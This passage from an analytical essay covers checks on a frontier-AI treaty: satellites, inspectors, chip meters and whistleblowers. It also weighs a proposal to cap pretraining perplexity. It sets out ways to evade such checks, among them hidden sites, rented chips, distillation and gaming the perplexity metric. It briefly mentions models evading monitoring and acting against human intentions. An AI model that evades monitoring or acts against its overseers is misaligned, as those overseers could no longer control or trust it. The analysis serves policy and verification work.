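Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state actively hid its data centres, though they think the upper end would be difficult. Their figures rest on a single public analysis of satellite images, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. One suggested hiding place is the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could train frontier models on the seabed and whether heat,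 sound or cameras would reveal it. According to the paper, nobody had seriously investigated how detectable such sites are.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to find out how the owner uses them. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include on-site inspectors. In the strictest version, countries would move all their AI chips into monitored buildings and give inspectors continuing access. Cameras and meters would record activity, and inspectors could rerun declared training jobs to check the operator's account. If inspectors still could not tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off.

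Koopmanschap and Barten consider this technically sufficient because cutting the power to a whole building would always work as a last resort. They do not assess whether governments or companies would accept it. Biological weapons inspectors never had such a simple remedy, but they also never asked a country to put its whole drug industry under guard.

Devices might reduce the need for people in the building. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes three kinds:

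- The newest chips already have a feature called confidential computing. A developer and an outside tester can run agreed code on a secret model and a secret test, and learn only the result. The board doubts that this would withstand every attack a state could mount.
- Meters added to existing equipment could record how much energy chips use and how they exchange data, and show whether anyone had tampered with the record. They could not show what the chips were computing.
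- Future chips could confirm the computation itself, perhaps even after physical tampering by a state.

Experts disagree widely about how soon rival states could rely on such hardware. The board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Even on an optimistic view, fitting enough of the world's chips with advanced devices would take a few years, so the board suggests starting with self-reporting and computer logs that are hard to falsify.

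Each side would suspect the other's monitoring devices of having a hidden back door. A later paper, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a group of chips without a processor that both sides have to trust. The record would provide raw evidence of what the chips did, but somebody would still have to work out whether the agreement allowed it. The method also does not cover undeclared chips.

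Such devices could help with the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, where a country may have to reveal more than is safe to satisfy its rival. A meter that reported only the amount of training would lower **a**, the openness the rival needs. But the board warns that even the location and capacity of a data centre could give away strategic secrets.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

People who know about a violation could expose what satellites miss, as Pasechnik did. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists whistleblower protection as one of four routes to verification, alongside audits, software and hardware, but does not explain how it would work. Five of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey include whistleblower protection, and four include interviews or other human intelligence.

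Whistleblowing is the oldest of these methods and the hardest to rely on in planning. The BWC's members had no way to make a Soviet scientist defect sooner. An AI agreement could require companies to let inspectors interview staff in private and promise to protect anyone who reported a breach, but a government that was itself cheating would be unlikely to honour that promise. Smaller projects, which satellites are most likely to miss, also have fewer potential whistleblowers.

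Insiders matter most if an agreement restricts research as well as large training runs, as the draft by Scher and colleagues would. A better training method can begin as one person's idea and spread through conversation. Research is the part of AI development most like germ weapons work, where the decisive step may happen in an ordinary laboratory among people with lawful jobs. Two of the eight proposals would monitor where AI researchers work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) is an early attempt to work out more detailed checks.

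### Ways around a chip count

Even an accurate count of a country's chips can be a poor measure of its AI capabilities. *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, a commentator's newsletter (Parekh, 2026), lists three American sources of Chinese progress: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in nearby countries, and the outputs of American models.

Smuggling removes chips from the sales records, so the records may overstate one country's capacity and understate another's. Renting chips abroad can add more capacity than smuggling. Chinese users will have access to about a million H100-equivalents in foreign data centres in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026), a Russian trade report citing the *South China Morning Post*. The 2026 figure is about 12 times Horinger's estimated capacity, and a satellite survey of China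 would miss all of it.

Rented chips may nevertheless be easier to police than hidden ones, because their owner knows who the customer is. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests that developers report large training runs in advance and that data centre companies confirm the report before supplying the chips. The board considers this technically feasible, but it would work only if the countries where those companies operate took part. The United States is already tightening its own rules. In November 2026 it announced a rule that gives the commerce secretary wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards (Wang, 2026, *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*).

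Distillation, or training a model on a rival's outputs, is a different kind of evasion. It gives a country a better model from the same number of chips, and inspectors would see only the number of chips. The company whose model is being copied may notice unusual use, but it can't see the training that follows.

More efficient training may be the most serious problem. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, far fewer than outsiders had estimated. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal 2026) reports that some of these were frontier models. Two of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey would ban only training above 10²⁷ operations. Those bans would not have stopped most of Anthropic's models that year, though both proposals would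 also require licences from 10²⁵. Lowering the limit would help for a time, but the table shows that smaller and less visible sites could then break it.

Outsiders also cannot judge a company's progress by testing the models it sells. According to Faisal, the best point on the curve Anthropic published belongs to an internal system that it had not released. OpenAI's figures also include an internal model well ahead of its latest public one. A laboratory that wanted to hide a breach could keep the model for its own use, and would lose little by doing so if the model's main value was in speeding up AI research.

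### The dispute over what to limit

If chips are an increasingly poor measure of ability, an agreement could limit ability more directly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a way to measure it on 22 November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that AI companies compare how well their models predict text. This is what models learn in pretraining, the first stage of training, and Pachocki considers it the source of most of their intelligence. The measure is called perplexity. If *q* is the probability that a model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, then

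**perplexity = exp(−average of ln *q*)**

A model that always gives the right answer a probability of a quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it a half has a perplexity of 2, which is better. Pretraining loss, the other common measure, is the logarithm of perplexity. Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He also published OpenAI's figures, though companies rarely release theirs.

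Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December with Anthropic's figures and some objections. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

Loss does not capture the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks such as coding and receive rewards for good results. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of an index of overall ability.

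| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set at GPT-4's level would have allowed most of the progress in between. Such a limit would be more useful now, because pretraining has improved sharply since GPT-5.3.

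Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a simple example. A company could train a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give every Z a probability of zero, so by the formula above its perplexity would be infinite, and it would satisfy any limit. Auditors would spot that trick, but subtler ones might look like ordinary research, because a company might have good reasons to train on unusual data that happened to worsen the score. Auditors would then have to judge intent, as inspectors do with dual-use biology.

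The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this training and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a summary by a Chinese technology site.

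Perplexity still has some use despite these problems. Pachocki had already acknowledged that it misses later training and is hard to compare between companies. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much a cap might slow progress by studying models that anyone can download. Those with the same perplexity still improved over time, but only 52 per cent as fast as the best models. If that held for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal on balance, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think such a party could fairly easily prepare a shared set of text for testing every company's models.

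Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also wants more attention to monitoring and to AI's share of research work. These measures are closer to the dangers people worry about, but outsiders cannot take them from satellite images because they require access to the model. Rival countries would therefore need something like Amodei's embedded evaluators, with each government admitting people the other trusts. A government can count a rival's chips without being let in, although chip counts are a worse measure.

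### What a cheater would lose

Most research on checking AI agreements doesn't address what should happen after a violation is detected. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, leave that question open, although Ikle had asked it 65 years earlier.

The United Nations would be an unreliable enforcer because the United States and China could both veto action in the Security Council, as the Soviet Union could over Sverdlovsk. Finke describes a stronger means of enforcement, in which each country holds electronic keys to the others' AI hardware and can stop it by withholding them. Four of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey include some kind of remote off switch. A government would have to trust that no one would misuse such a switch in a crisis, and the switch would work only on hardware already in the scheme, which would not include hardware at a secret site.

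Trade restrictions are a more familiar penalty. Salib and Simon Goldstein propose throttling in an article subtitled *Trade Throttling for Pacing*. In the exchange the subtitle describes, the United States would give up the threat of throttling and China would agree to pace its AI. The same threat could then deter a breach, because China would know that the restrictions could return.

For that threat to work, Washington would have to hold something back. Parekh describes it acting against smuggling, rented chips and distillation all at once in November 2026. If those measures succeed and stay in force, Washington will have little left to cut off when China breaks an agreement. The Carter administration had the same problem with Moscow in 1980. The threat will also weaken as Huawei improves, and even today a cutoff would take effect slowly, because the chips China already has would keep working.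 A cutoff also could not punish an American violation, so China would probably want some leverage of its own.

### How quickly a cheater could gain

In the inequality, a state cheats when G > p × r × C + N. G is probably larger for frontier AI than it was for germ weapons, though people who think leads are narrow and short-lived would disagree. G may also grow while an agreement lasts. Larsen and colleagues point out that companies would keep discovering better training methods they were not allowed to use. A company or country that broke the limit could then apply all of these methods at once and quickly return to something close to the old trend. A cheater could therefore gain more in its first few months if everyone else had complied for longer.

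Leaving sanctions aside, C may be smaller for AI. C includes the loss of the weapon if the cheater has to give it up. A state can destroy a stock of anthrax in front of witnesses, but a trained model is a file that its owner can copy, and the researchers would still know what they learned while making it.

The chance of exposure, p, depends on speed as well as visibility, because exposure counts only if it comes before the cheater has had most of the benefit. The table uses the earlier formula for repeated visits, treating each month as a visit, with invented chances that inspectors or intelligence agencies discover the project in a given month.

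| Monthly chance of discovery | Cheater needs 6 months | Cheater needs 2 years | Cheater needs 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 21% | 70% |
| 5% | 26% | 71% | Over 99% |
| 20% | 74% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

A 1 per cent chance of detection each month would probably be enough to expose a ten-year weapons programme in time. For a six-month AI project, the monthly chance would have to be about 18 per cent to give the same overall chance of detection. Chip records and satellite images might reach that level for a new site the size of Horinger. They would be much less likely to reach it for a site of 1,000 chips, or for a known data centre that quietly switched to forbidden work.

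With the earlier values of C = 40 and N = 3, and other states always responding, an AI lead worth only 10 gives the same threshold for p as before, 17.5 per cent. A monthly detection chance of 5 per cent is then enough even against a six-month project. If the lead is worth 30, p has to exceed 67.5 per cent, which requires a monthly chance of 20 per cent for the same project, as the table shows. At that value, if other states respond to only half the violations they discover, even certain detection does not deter cheating, because the cheater expects to lose 23 and gain 30.
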